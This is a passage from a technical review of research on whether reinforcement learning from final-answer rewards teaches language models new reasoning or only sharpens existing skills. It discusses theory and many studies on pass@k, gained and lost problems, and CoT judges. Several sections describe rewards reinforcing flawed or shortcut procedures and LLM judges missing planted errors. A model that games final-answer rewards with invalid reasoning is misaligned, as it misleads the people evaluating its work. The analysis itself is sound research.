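The length of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, its mathematics scores had improved a great deal, but its scores on some other subjects had hardly changed or had fallen. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test. Performance on many benchmarks fell at first and recovered later, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

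Ren and colleagues also compared two ways of using 640 training steps. Eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on the science test, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Weaker models benefited less and tended to copy the length of the solutions but not their useful habits, such as going back to correct an error. Kong and colleagues made only two passes over the data in the SFT stage of their string experiment. The traces were much shorter and easier to fit, so more passes might not have helped, but the weak results after that stage do not show what longer imitation could have achieved.

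## Whether a final-answer reward selects correct steps

Suppose a model working on func_10(func_14(func_2(x))) always skips func_2, which deletes vowels. It gets "htoek" wrong, but it gets the right answer and the full reward on an input without vowels, such as "htk". A final-answer reward can therefore reinforce a wrong procedure. For training to favour the correct procedure, correct steps have to lead to right answers more often than the alternatives.

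### The advantage of choosing the right operation

Barzilai and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of S steps. At each step, the model picks one operation from a fixed set and applies it to the text so far to produce the next token. One sequence of operations is the correct solution. A program checks the final result, and the model trains only on attempts that pass.

How training affects an operation depends on its *task-advantage ratio*:

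ρ = P(success | the model chooses the operation at this step) / P(success | it chooses another).

If attempts succeed 50% of the time with the operation and 10% of the time without it, ρ is 5. The model chooses among operations according to their scores, and the expected change in an operation's score after one update is

ηγ² · P(chosen | success) · (1 − P(chosen)) · (1 − 1/ρ),

where η is the learning rate and γ is a constant. The last factor gives the direction: the operation becomes more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below. The other factors make the change small when the model almost never or almost always chooses the operation. Apart from the constant ηγ², the formula is algebraically equal to the one in Kong and colleagues' enrichment proposition.

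The main positive result assumes a uniform advantage. At every step, the correct operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α, every wrong one has a ratio below 1, and this stays true as the model improves. The number of updates needed is then at most of the order of

(1 + 1/α) · S² · log(S/m) / m²,

where m is the smaller of two numbers: the failure rate the trainer will accept and the lowest starting probability of a correct operation. Doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples the number of updates.

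The formula counts updates but not the failed attempts made before finding a success, because the theorem takes the successful attempts as given. A starting model that practically never succeeds is therefore still a problem. For example, a model that picks the right operation half the time and recovers from half of its wrong steps solves an S-step problem in 0.75^S of attempts, which is 0.3% for 20 steps and about one in 1.8 million for 50.

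### When one correct step is worth something

The size of α depends on how a wrong step affects the answer. In a parity problem, the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at positions the model has to discover. The model goes through the list and either multiplies its running product by each number or skips it. A single wrong choice adds or omits a factor that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the final answer is right half the time. Further wrong choices don't lower that rate.

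A correct choice at one position therefore helps only if the other d − 1 choices are also correct. A model that chooses at random gets those right with probability 1/2^(d−1). Its success rate is ½(1 + 1/2^(d−1)) after a correct choice and ½ after a wrong one, which gives α = 1/2^(d−1). With 3 positions, the rates are 62.5% and 50%. With 20 positions, α is about one in 524,000. The bound on the number of updates grows exponentially with the length of the list.

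Barzilai and colleagues contrast this with problems where a model can recover from mistakes. In these problems, each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by some λ below 1, so the correct operation has a ratio of 1/λ however long the chain is. Skipping func_2 is one such mistake. If 10% of inputs have no vowels at that point, λ is 0.1 and the ratio is 10. Barzilai and colleagues expect ordinary reasoning problems to resemble these more than parity. That seems right for the string task, because most mistakes there change the output.

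### A reward that teaches the wrong procedure

In their counterexample, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. Writing 1, 1 passes for both prompts. Writing 2, 2 passes only when the prompt is 1, and everything else fails. The correct procedure is therefore to write 1 twice. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step:

- If the first digit is 1, the attempt succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p.
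- If the first digit is 2, the second must be 2 and the prompt must be 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2.

The task-advantage ratio is thus 2p/(1 − p), both for writing 1 first and for the second step. It is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. With very large batches, a model that starts with p above 1/3 reaches 100% success, and one that starts below 1/3 ends up writing 2, 2 and stays at 50%.

At p = 0.25, the model initially succeeds in 0.25² + 0.75²/2 ≈ 34% of attempts. Its success rate then rises steadily to 50% as it stops using the only procedure that always works, so a trainer who looked only at the reward would see only improvement.

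The threshold depends on how much each prompt counts. Prompt 1 accepts two procedures, so it supplies more of the successes. If the trainer collected equal numbers of successes from both prompts, the model would learn the correct procedure from any p above zero. GRPO's threshold falls in between, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. Repeating the calculation with GRPO's advantages and very large groups gives a threshold of 1/4. GRPO's use of failures can suppress invalid shortcuts that RFT keeps, but the model still fails to learn the correct procedure when p is below that threshold.

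These results are for a much simpler system than a language model. Training can select among its operations but can't improve them or create new ones. Each operation also has a separate parameter at each step, so learning to use func_2 as the first step of a chain would not help the model use it as the third. The theory therefore explains which known steps a reward selects, but it can't show whether reward makes a hidden sub-step reusable elsewhere. It also leaves out failed attempts and any penalty for drift.

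### Information in the outcome and the ability to use it

The training method makes parity hard to learn from rewards, even though the outcomes contain enough information. Each example with a known answer gives a linear equation about which positions count, and slightly more than d examples are usually enough to identify those positions.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove something similar for a broad class of problems. They start with a fixed collection of attempts, each with only a total reward. A program estimates a reward for every step so that the sums match the totals, then passes these estimates to a method that requires step rewards. When they use the estimates to predict how well a new policy will do, the error is at most of the order of

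H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how much more often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation than the policy that produced the data. If C is small, outcome feedback is almost as good as step feedback, up to a factor that grows polynomially with H.

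A small C is easier to achieve than good coverage of whole solutions. Suppose the data come from a policy that makes the right choice half the time at each of 10 steps. Complete correct solutions are then 1,024 times rarer in the data than under a perfect policy. If the situation depends only on the step number, C is 2. But for a language model, the situation normally includes everything written so far, so only one path leads to each situation and C is also 1,024. The guarantee helps only if the learner can treat different traces as having reached the same point, for example because they have all produced the string "htk".

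*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar near-equivalence for learners that gather their own data, under a related coverage condition. It also describes a setting in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. Neither result guarantees that GRPO will find the correct steps, because it never estimates a reward for each step.

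Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step rewards from outcomes when the trainer can sample continuations from a partial trace. The reward for a step is its advantage, the success rate after that step minus the average success rate just before it. The advantage measures the same thing as the task-advantage ratio, but as a difference.

### Proofs for simplified transformers

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that final-answer rewards can produce step-by-step computation in a transformer with one simplified layer. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points and gives a starting point, and the model has to name the end of the chain containing that starting point. The model can write intermediate points first, but the reward depends only on the last point it writes. The model can therefore also succeed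 by moving back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end.

Training nevertheless teaches the model to move forward one link at a time if enough of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end. The training time needed grows with n², and the model can then handle any starting point. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after training time exponential in n. On a long route, an untrained model almost certainly jumps to an unrelated point and is then equally likely to finish at either end, so one correct step makes almost no difference to where it finishes, as in parity. The proof also assumes the model starts out more likely to move forward than backward.

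Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same dependence on easy problems when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mix from 1 to 10 raised it to 91.6%, even though it included no problems as hard as the test problems. A language model classified 100 correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, and judged that 98 followed the natural procedure of tracing the chain back and then computing the values in order.

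*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a one-layer transformer learns parity when it writes intermediate products before its answer. With a reward for every step, the model learns the whole chain in one update. With a reward only for the final answer, the update contains little information about which positions matter. Supervised training also teaches all the steps in one update if the model is given the correct earlier steps, but it takes one update per step if the model continues from its own. In this setting, the kind of feedback matters more than whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning.

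*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a search task in which a model trained only on ideal solutions searches inefficiently, while one trained by reward learns to backtrack efficiently. Another model can then learn to do this by imitating the reward-trained model's traces, with the same bound on its expected search time, provided the traces cover all the relevant situations.

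### Are rewarded traces valid?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that final-answer rewards do select correct reasoning. They assume that a correct trace leads to the right answer with probability a and an incorrect one with a lower probability b. If a share c of the traces are correct and the groups are large, the average GRPO advantage is

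(1 − c)(a − b)/σ for correct traces and −c(a − b)/σ for incorrect ones,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that correct traces become steadily more common.

The assumption gives correct traces an advantage, but it does not always follow that GRPO makes them more likely. In the two-digit example, writing 1, 1 always passes, so it meets the assumption for both prompts. Yet at p = 0.2, GRPO makes it rarer, because every success with 2, 2 makes the model less likely to write 1 at either step. The individual correct steps therefore need an advantage too, not just the trace as a whole. Wen and colleagues also accept that their assumption can fail when habits from pretraining happen to produce right answers.

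To test the idea, they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a language model approves its reasoning. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 1 of those 4 has approved reasoning, pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, an RLVR model built on it. They used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters to judge each trace several times. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva. In their own training run, the share of right answers with approved reasoning rose from the start. But many right answers still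 had flawed reasoning after the model was getting most of the easier training problems right.

#### The judges miss planted mistakes

These results depend on the judge's accuracy. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges, including the original one, on 720 correct solutions and edited copies. One edit changed a number in the middle of the trace but left the final answer unchanged. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

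| Judge | Unedited | One wrong number in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6 | 98 | 98 |
| The judge used by Wen and colleagues | 90 | 92 |

Cutting off the last quarter of the reasoning while keeping the answer also made little difference. The two larger judges rejected far more solutions when the final answer was wrong, but they rejected fewer of these when the wrong answer also appeared throughout the trace. The original judge accepted most wrong answers too.

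A single altered number can look like a typing error in a sound argument, so judges may be better at catching mistakes that affect later steps. The audit also doesn't show that the base model's rejected traces were sound, and Wen and colleagues confirmed by hand that many of its right answers came from flawed reasoning. The main doubt is about the approved traces. The choice of metric also matters less for newer models. On average, pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 generation and by 4.1 points for current models.

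Judges can also be too strict. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) found that many models flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o classified errors with only 57.8% accuracy against human labels. The same paper reports that RLVR made a small model's steps more consistent on grade-school problems. Some of that gain follows automatically from more correct answers, because the paper counted every trace with a wrong answer as inconsistent.

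#### Lucky answers during training

Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, Ding and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the attempts by three models that reached the correct answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. Wen and colleagues had found that this share fell during training. The two studies used different models and judges, so it's hard to say which result is typical. In both, many attempts with flawed reasoning still earned rewards.

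Ding and colleagues then treated flawed attempts as failures. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on AIME24. They suggest that flawed solutions help a weak model get started but hold back a stronger one. Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 0 to a flawed one with the right answer and −1 to a wrong answer. In a group with 1 sound, 1 flawed and 6 wrong attempts, the mean reward is −0.625, so the flawed attempt is above average and becomes more likely. With 5 sound, 1 flawed and 2 wrong, the mean is 0.375, so the flawed attempt is below average and becomes less likely.

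A model seems to learn very little from some lucky answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studied problems that three small models initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these problems stayed below 10% after training, even though some attempts had earned a reward. They still lagged behind the other problems when every problem was given one success and seven failures in each batch.

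When the models answered these problems correctly, their reasoning was worse than in their correct answers to hard problems that they did learn. For example, when asked for the volume of a solid region, the model describes the region as a flat square, gives it an area of 256, multiplies by an unexplained 1/8 and gets 32, which is correct. The updates from correct answers to these problems also had little in common with the updates from other problems, so training on other problems did not help. Flawed reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because SFT on correct solutions from another model did not close it either.

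### Reading traces to check a model

A valid trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at every token and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the answer was just as likely before the reasoning as after it, the reasoning had little influence. They also removed the answer from each trace and asked another model to work it out, with and without the original question. If the two results matched, the trace alone contained enough information to find the answer.

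One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 40 reasoning tasks. The trace's influence on the answer fell on 19 tasks, and by a second measure the traces became less informative on 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so the model apparently didn't need the written steps. This may not apply to long chains of string functions, which are harder to compute without written steps.

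A short period of SFT on good traces before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them and kept accuracy at the level of ordinary RLVR. But neither measure checks whether each step is valid, and a trace can pass the second with necessary steps missing.

A right answer is therefore only weak evidence that the steps are right, as is a rising reward that the model is learning the intended procedure. Where a program can compute the intermediate results, as it can for string functions, it should check each of them. Testing the model on inputs where a likely shortcut gives a different answer also helps, such as strings with vowels for a model that may be skipping func_2. If only a language model can judge the steps, anyone relying on it first needs to know how many planted mistakes it catches and how many sound traces it rejects.

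## How to tell new ability from better sampling

Checking the steps in a trained model's valid solutions doesn't settle whether training taught it anything new, because the starting model might have been able to produce the same solutions. Researchers usually compare the two models' pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, at a large k. If the starting model fails a problem hundreds of times and the trained model solves it, training seems to have added something. This comparison can overstate or understate what training added.

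### What pass@k can miss

As the AIME example showed, lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. A model can get credit for a problem it hasn't solved by narrowing the answer down to some plausible numbers and trying them all. Guessing helps most when a model's answers vary, so it tends to favour the starting model over a trained one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

No number of failed attempts can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 1.2% would fail 256 times in a row about 5% of the time, so after 256 failures the true rate could still plausibly be about that high. After 1,024 failures, the highest plausible rate is about 0.3%. Reinforcement learning can still find such rare solutions, as it apparently did with Qu's Gemma model.

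An average over a benchmark also does not show which problems a model gained and which it lost. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from a test of Qwen3-14B on 30 problems that reinforcement learning sharpens a model but does not expand what it can do. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which is a drop from 20 problems solved to 19. That drop could reflect four losses and three gains, or chance. Several other studies from 2026 therefore follow individual problems through training.

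### Problems gained and lost

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems, with 8 attempts per problem and 20 passes through the data. They tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, with 256 attempts at each problem. The base model solved 711 at least once and never solved the other 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

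The table sorts these final gains and losses by the number of correct attempts, counted after training for the gains and before training for the losses.

| Correct attempts out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

A gain that rests on one correct attempt means little. If the model's success rate had not changed, that one success would have been equally likely to occur before or after training. For c successes, the chance that all of them come after training is

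C(256, c) / C(512, c),

which is 50% for one success, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. By the same reasoning, training that changed nothing would produce about as many gains as losses in every row of the table. Losses are far more common in every row, so the model really did lose problems. The gains are less certain, since a test of hundreds of problems will produce a few gains with five successes by chance.

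Suqin Yuan and colleagues also report that 134 of the 265 problems became solvable at one or more of six checkpoints, and 68 at two consecutive checkpoints. Much of this could happen without learning. If the success rate on a problem stays at 0.5% throughout training, the base model has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and the problem then has a 72% chance of counting as solved at each later checkpoint. Giving the base model another 256 attempts at each problem would show how many of the 265 it could solve without further training.

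They attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its true success rate is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 100%. More practice on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it can make the model's attempts less varied. Results from later in training fit this explanation. On two of the benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between passes 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

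Suqin Yuan and colleagues tested the explanation by updating the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. Standard GRPO gives no training signal from those attempts, so they used a method that gives each failure its own negative weight. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

Training in this experiment only made the sampled wrong attempts less likely and never rewarded a correct one. That left more probability for everything else, including rare correct solutions. The experiment also didn't separate problems the model can't solve from those it rarely solves. On a problem with a pass@256 of 90%, the model still fails eight times in a row 93% of the time. The result suggests that variety helps the model find more solutions, but it doesn't show that the model built a new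 procedure. It also qualifies the finding of Xiong and colleagues that training on all-failed groups does harm, because they measured average accuracy and not success over many attempts.

A refined version of the method gives the most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those with four or more. The trained model's pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks and rose from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 problems to 19) on AIME 2025. Pass@1 on MATH-500 still improved from 64.5% to 75.6%. The method therefore helped mostly by preserving what the model could already do.

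### Rare solutions are the easiest to lose

If a model reaches a solution in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will miss it about 92% of the time. While that solution goes unrewarded, updates from other problems change the parameters that all problems share, and these changes can make it even rarer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that this is why pass@k falls at large k.

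Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH and sorted 3,000 other problems by the base model's success rate. On problems that the base model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts, training lowered pass@256 by an average of 39 points. It lowered pass@256 only slightly on easier problems and produced almost no new successes on harder ones.

Zhou then changed the training rule for problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Instead of applying GRPO to these problems, the trainer penalised the model for drifting away from the base model on them. On the Omni-MATH test, this gave a pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO, and a pass@1 of 29.0%, compared with 25.1%.

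However, the reported numbers are inconsistent. Zhou gives an average of 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but 201 in all groups combined. One of Zhou's three GRPO runs also has exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 on both Omni-MATH and MATH500 as the step-150 model of Yue and colleagues. These four exact matches are surprising because Zhou's runs lasted 1,000 steps. The size of the effect needs an independent check.

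The overtraining study gives some support for the general pattern. Of its 152 lost problems, 120 had fewer than five correct attempts out of 256 before training, a success rate below 2%. Chance explains some of these losses, but only 35 of the gained problems had so few correct attempts after training, so rare solutions seem to disappear more often than they appear.

### Narrowing at the start of a solution

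A model can stop producing a solution because it no longer starts that solution or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished between these possibilities using Countdown number puzzles, because a program can list every valid solution. For 4, 5, 7 and 9 with a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and another is 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Both begin with "4 ×", which Zhou and Li call the entrance.

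They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Proximal Policy Optimization and tested it on 150 puzzles. The last column of the table gives the average share of each puzzle's solutions that the model found in 320 attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

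Compared with the base model, the trained model seems to solve a wider set of puzzles, but compared with step 50 of the same run, it seems to solve a narrower one. Part of the early rise probably came from better formatting, because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid form. After step 50, the model no longer solved 33 of the 91 puzzles it had solved before, and it solved no new ones.

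Zhou and Li then measured the probability the model assigned to 1,530 solutions written by a program. Between steps 25 and 275, each token up to the first operator became roughly 90 times less likely on average, while each later token became only about 1.3 times less likely. The model had largely stopped starting these solutions, but training had made it better at finishing them. When given the tokens up to the first operator, such as "4 ×", it completed a valid solution 21.2% of the time at step 275, compared with 11.3% at step 50.

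The step-275 model failed each of the lost puzzles in all 2,048 attempts. But when Zhou and Li inserted a suitable entrance into its failed attempts, it completed a solution from there 17.6% of the time, compared with a reference rate of 4.4% from listing the possible continuations. The entrance shortens the search, so this doesn't show that the model could find one on its own. Still, thousands of failures at a whole problem don't mean that a model lacks the steps.

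In the string task, the prompt fixes the order of the functions, so the model doesn't have to choose how to start. That may be one reason reinforcement learning could improve results on longer chains there without the losses that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in larger models. Across six mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 37.9% to 51.0% but raised pass@64 only from 75.4% to 76.0%. The model's first calculations became less varied. When Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but it had dropped, it reached a valid solution 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. Mistakes later in the solution mattered more on longer problems, though.

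Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of solutions a model finds. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model already trained by SFT and then on preferences between answers, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, with only a small loss of variety in the first calculation. In the same study, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on several solutions to each Countdown puzzle found 70.9% of all solutions to the test puzzles, compared with 26.8% for a similar model after GRPO. Its pass@1 was lower, however, at 33.3% against 42.9%. The share of solutions found rose from 47.1% with one training solution per puzzle to 76.6% with eight. Imitation also did much better in the mathematics experiments of Hou and colleagues when the model saw several ways to solve each problem.

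### Gains on hard problems, losses on easy ones

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*). They first studied a small classifier for handwritten digits, pretrained on many examples of some digits and few of others. Its pass@k fell when they rewarded it for correct labels, but there was no such fall in a network that started from random parameters.

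For language models, they measured how far reinforcement learning had moved the model from its starting point. If the parameters change only slightly, a linear formula predicts the new scores z for possible next tokens:

new z ≈ old z + (gradient of z) · (change in parameters).

The KL divergence between the real model and this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reward, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by SFT. Reward training also changed the models' internal activations much less than SFT did. Consistent with this, Bangera and Gupta used probes and found no change in how a small model represented arithmetic mistakes.

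The SFT and reward-trained models had learned from different data, so the training method may not account for the whole gap. A small change in the parameters also doesn't rule out a new ability, because a slight improvement at every step can make a long chain solvable. The mathematics and programming models in this comparison hadn't trained on tasks that isolate composition. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning rebuilds the model's representations, but the composition view doesn't require that.

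Nguyen and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different subsets of MATH. The table gives pass@128 in percent after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems preserved pass@128 best, but its gains over the untrained model were at most 1.1 points and were measured in a single run. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it did better than training on all problems but still lowered the score on OlympiadBench from 61.0% to 57.8%. To define "hard", the researchers ranked problems by accuracy after an earlier reinforcement-learning run and discarded problems never solved in that run, so even the hardest ones left were problems the method could learn.

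When training on the hard problems continued up to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on problems the base model had never solved. Chance alone would produce some successes on those problems but not a steady rise, so the rise is better evidence of new ability than a count of successes at one checkpoint. Over the same period, the model got worse at easier problems and the linear approximation began to break down, which suggests that learning the hard problems required larger changes to the model.

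### Does longer training add new solutions?

Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) in 2025, and their main claim was that longer training expands what a model can solve. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the expansion occurred in less familiar domains where the starting model did badly. They suggest that forgetting does little harm there because the model could solve few problems to begin with.

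Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a harder test for such claims in *MATH-Beyond*. They collected high-school competition problems that small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts but that at least one stronger model could answer. For each trained model, they took the problems its base model had failed and counted how many the trained model could solve in 1,024 attempts.

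| Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
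| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

With additional training, ProRL's second version solved only two more problems than the first. Skywork-OR1, whose training included settings meant to encourage exploration, did better. The distilled models did best by far, but they had learned from stronger teachers, as in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues start from problems that the base model failed, so their measure can show gains but not losses. Some of the gains may also be luck. A base model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and all the answers are whole numbers, which a model can sometimes guess. Gains on nine or eleven of 115 problems are therefore modest evidence for expansion.

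Resampling can remove much of this uncertainty, and Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, used it on 20 released models, including the second version of ProRL. All of them had started from models that already reasoned at length. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the change from giving an answer within the token limit more or less often.
- *Reliability* is the change in accuracy among finished attempts.
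- *Reach* is the change from problems that one model solves and the other finishes but gets wrong in all eight attempts. Yang subtracts the starting model's wins from the trained model's.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from whether the model finished its answers within the limit. When the limit was high enough for it to finish, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve some of the time. Solving problems that were previously out of reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets.

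Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In the largest batch, of 121 problems, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. On another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when both produced new answers, and on 9 the answers differed only in form. That left 3 real gains. A smaller batch added 2, for a total of 5 out of 144. Two of the five came from ProRL's second version.

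Reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens in some attempts, even if it never got the answer right. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens. Whether solving them is a new ability depends partly on how many tokens the starting model should get.

Yang also used a language model to identify the step that separated a right solution from a wrong one, on problems that the trained model solved more often than the starting model. All 26 steps it identified also appeared in the starting model's attempts, even in wrong ones, but in 17 cases the wrong attempts didn't complete the step. This is some of the most direct evidence for sharpening at the level of steps, although it relies on a language model to identify the steps and covers few problems. In a separate small training run, repeated practice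 on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate from 10% to 28% but didn't help on other hard problems, whereas the gains on string functions carried over more widely.

Other results are more favourable to expansion. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested a model on 100 hard olympiad problems after SFT followed by reinforcement learning with an added incentive for novelty. The model solved 29 problems that the base model had missed and missed 5 that the base model had solved. Compared with the model after SFT alone, it gained 24 and lost 9. Each model made only 32 attempts per problem, so rare solutions could account for part of the gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Most formatting changes came in the first 50 steps, and improvements in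 reasoning came later. A short run may therefore miss those improvements, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the base model couldn't have found the same solutions.

On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the evidence for sharpening is stronger than the evidence for expansion. Standard training leaves more problems newly unsolved than newly solved, most apparent gains disappear when the starting model gets more attempts, and trained models can often still finish solutions they no longer start. A smaller number of gains are hard to explain by luck, especially those that grow with practice on hard problems. The losses also aren't inevitable with reinforcement learning, since changing the training problems or the earlier stages can prevent many of them. None of these studies contradicts the gains on long chains of string functions, where the starting model had more room to improve.

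### What new mathematical proofs add

By autumn 2026, AI systems had solved open mathematical problems. Models can therefore produce new solutions, so the sharpening view can't mean that they only repeat solutions from their training data. But a proof can be new to mathematics and still lie within the base model's effective support, for example as a rare combination of familiar steps. Pretraining, search, tools and the number of attempts may also have contributed to these results. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problem, with the same tools and computing budget.

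### Measurements that would separate the views

The string task suits a decisive test because a program can check every intermediate result and long output strings are hard to guess. Researchers could start with a model that has imitated chains of three functions but never practised func_2 alone. Before any reinforcement learning, they would test it on func_2 alone, on func_2 as the next step in a partly completed chain, and on whole new chains. They should allow at least as many attempts as in the training run, and enough tokens for the model to finish.

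They would then train copies of this model on the same new chains by different methods. One copy would use GRPO, another would use online RFT with equally fresh attempts, and a third would imitate an equal number of correct traces that the starting model had produced before this stage. They would need to tune the settings for each method equally carefully and run each method several times.

The views predict different results:

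| Measurement | Result that favours sharpening | Result that favours new ability |
|---|---|---|
| func_2 alone, before and after | The starting model already succeeds at times, and training makes this more common | The starting model fails in as many attempts as training used, and the trained model succeeds reliably |
| New chains, compared with the reliability of their steps | More reliable steps account for the whole gain | The gain is larger than more reliable steps can explain |
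| Unsolved problems, with fresh attempts by both models | The starting model solves most of the apparent gains | The gains remain, and they outnumber losses judged by the same standard |
| Problems with the first step supplied | The starting model can finish them about as well as the trained model | Only the trained model can finish them |

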